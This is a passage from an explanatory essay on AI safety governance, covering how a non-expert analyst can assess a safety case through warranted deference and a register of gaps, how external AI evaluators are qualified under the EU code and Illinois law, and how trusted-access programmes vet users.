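- **Challenge.** When someone gives her a plausible AI-written summary with a mistake in its logic, she finds the mistake.
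- **Revise.** If a safeguard fails, she can say which smaller claim the evidence would still support.

These tasks require her to know roughly where attackers fail and why, which is more than she would learn from a newspaper, but none of them requires a laboratory method.

Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody can directly understand everything in a large safety case. They allow "warranted deference", where someone can't reconstruct part of the argument but knows what it contributes and has good grounds to trust the people who can. That person has to state those grounds. "The company's experts checked it" wouldn't be enough, but "two virologists marked the answers separately, neither works for the company, and both had passed a blind test" might be.

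The statement also includes a register of what she doesn't understand. Each entry records how well she grasps something and whether her decision depends on it. The analyst's might begin like this:

| Item | Her grasp | Does her advice depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to carry out the hardest step | Knows only its role | No, she needs only the failure rate | Records the gap and moves on |
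| Whether the model's advice on that step is correct | None | Yes | Defers to the two virologists and gives her reasons |
| Whether determined users can get past the safeguards | Partial | Yes | Asks for testers' hours and success rates |
| Whether the steps of an attack are really independent | Partial | Yes | Recalculates with other assumptions |

The last row is an example of what Barrett and colleagues, borrowing a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, call a felicitous falsehood, a simplification that isn't strictly true but helps people understand. Treating an attack as a series of independent steps makes the arithmetic easy and shows why the hardest step matters. It would be misleading if people who succeeded at one step were much more likely than others to succeed at the next.

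Secrecy creates a problem that the register's designers didn't address. The analyst can list only the gaps she knows about. If a restricted file showed that the company had tested the wrong step, her register would have no row for that. Someone who has read the file should therefore check her register and tell her whether an important row is missing, even if they can't tell her what belongs in it.

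Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write software for machines that work alongside people. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the case, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They concluded that they couldn't justify using the agent as planned, and changed the decision they were assessing to whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of the case they had built themselves.

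The team designed tasks for all five capabilities but did not try them on a decision-maker, so there is no evidence yet that people who do well on them make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what happens when deference runs through several people, such as a chief executive who trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. The minister, the analyst, the virologists and the company form a similar chain. Her statement would show where each person relies on another, so a critic would at least know where to start.

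### Who qualifies the evaluators?

Laws and codes have begun to require outside checks on AI developers, and each has to specify who may do them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this requirement as relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and strict rules on security and confidentiality. A company is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

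The code calls for evaluators who are both knowledgeable and trustworthy, but in practice the company seems to be the first to judge this, since it has to find the evaluators. While the code was still a draft, the think tank interface recommended in its *Position Statement* that the EU's AI Office set up a clear accreditation scheme covering evaluators' competence, independence and integrity. It argued that this would also make companies more willing to share information.

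Illinois went further than other US states with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. California and New York only require them to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in AI safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Critics object that there are no nationally recognised standards for auditing AI.

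The Illinois auditor's main job is to check whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. If a company has promised to test its models with virologists, the auditor can confirm that it did so without reading any dangerous answers. Judging whether the test was any good takes someone who knows biology. The health ministry could therefore learn very little about the danger from a clean audit, even an accurate one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluation teams should collectively have the necessary expertise, drawing on several organisations where needed.

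The law addresses the kind of interest that Goldman worried about. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that auditors may have no financial stake in the developer beyond their fee, which can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Goldman makes the same point about expert witnesses who regularly testify for one side, since their next job depends on how they perform in the current one.

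Under both the EU code and the Illinois law, the developer hires the evaluator, and somebody else may object later. A chemical laboratory, by contrast, must pass tests set by others before it can analyse real samples for the OPCW. Regulators could require the same of AI evaluators, at least for the parts of the job that have right answers. For example, they could plant known errors in a set of test results and accredit only the firms that find most of them.

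### Trusted access to AI models

AI companies make similar decisions about their users. Trusted-access programmes give approved biologists and security researchers fuller answers than the public gets. The scheme by Marshall and colleagues, for example, would give verified scientists access to some risky laboratory knowledge. The company has to decide what to verify about each applicant.

Testing applicants' knowledge would be the wrong place to start. It would keep out novices, including those who might gain the most from dangerous advice, but admit a skilled biologist with bad intentions. The people in Anthropic's five cases from 2026 were working scientists who could presumably have passed an exam in their own subjects, but Anthropic needed to know whom they worked for and what the research was for.

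A security clearance comes closer to testing whether someone intends harm, but a company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. The company can confirm someone's identity, employer and project, and watch how they use the model. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm, and the checks reject 90% of those ten and 5% of everyone else. One dangerous applicant would get in, and about 500 honest ones would be turned away. They would probably include many people without a well-known employer, such as independent security researchers and scientists in poorer countries.

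An AI company can limit the damage from vetting mistakes by approving projects instead of people. A vaccine researcher might get full answers from the model about one family of viruses for a year, with the usual filters on everything else. If she turned out to be dishonest, or someone stole her account, the model would still refuse most dangerous requests.

The ministry's analyst might well qualify for such a programme, since she has an official employer and a good reason to ask. She could then read the same answer the model gives a virologist about the hardest step. But approval wouldn't enable her to tell whether the answer was right, as a virologist could, so she would still need Osman or Keller to check it.
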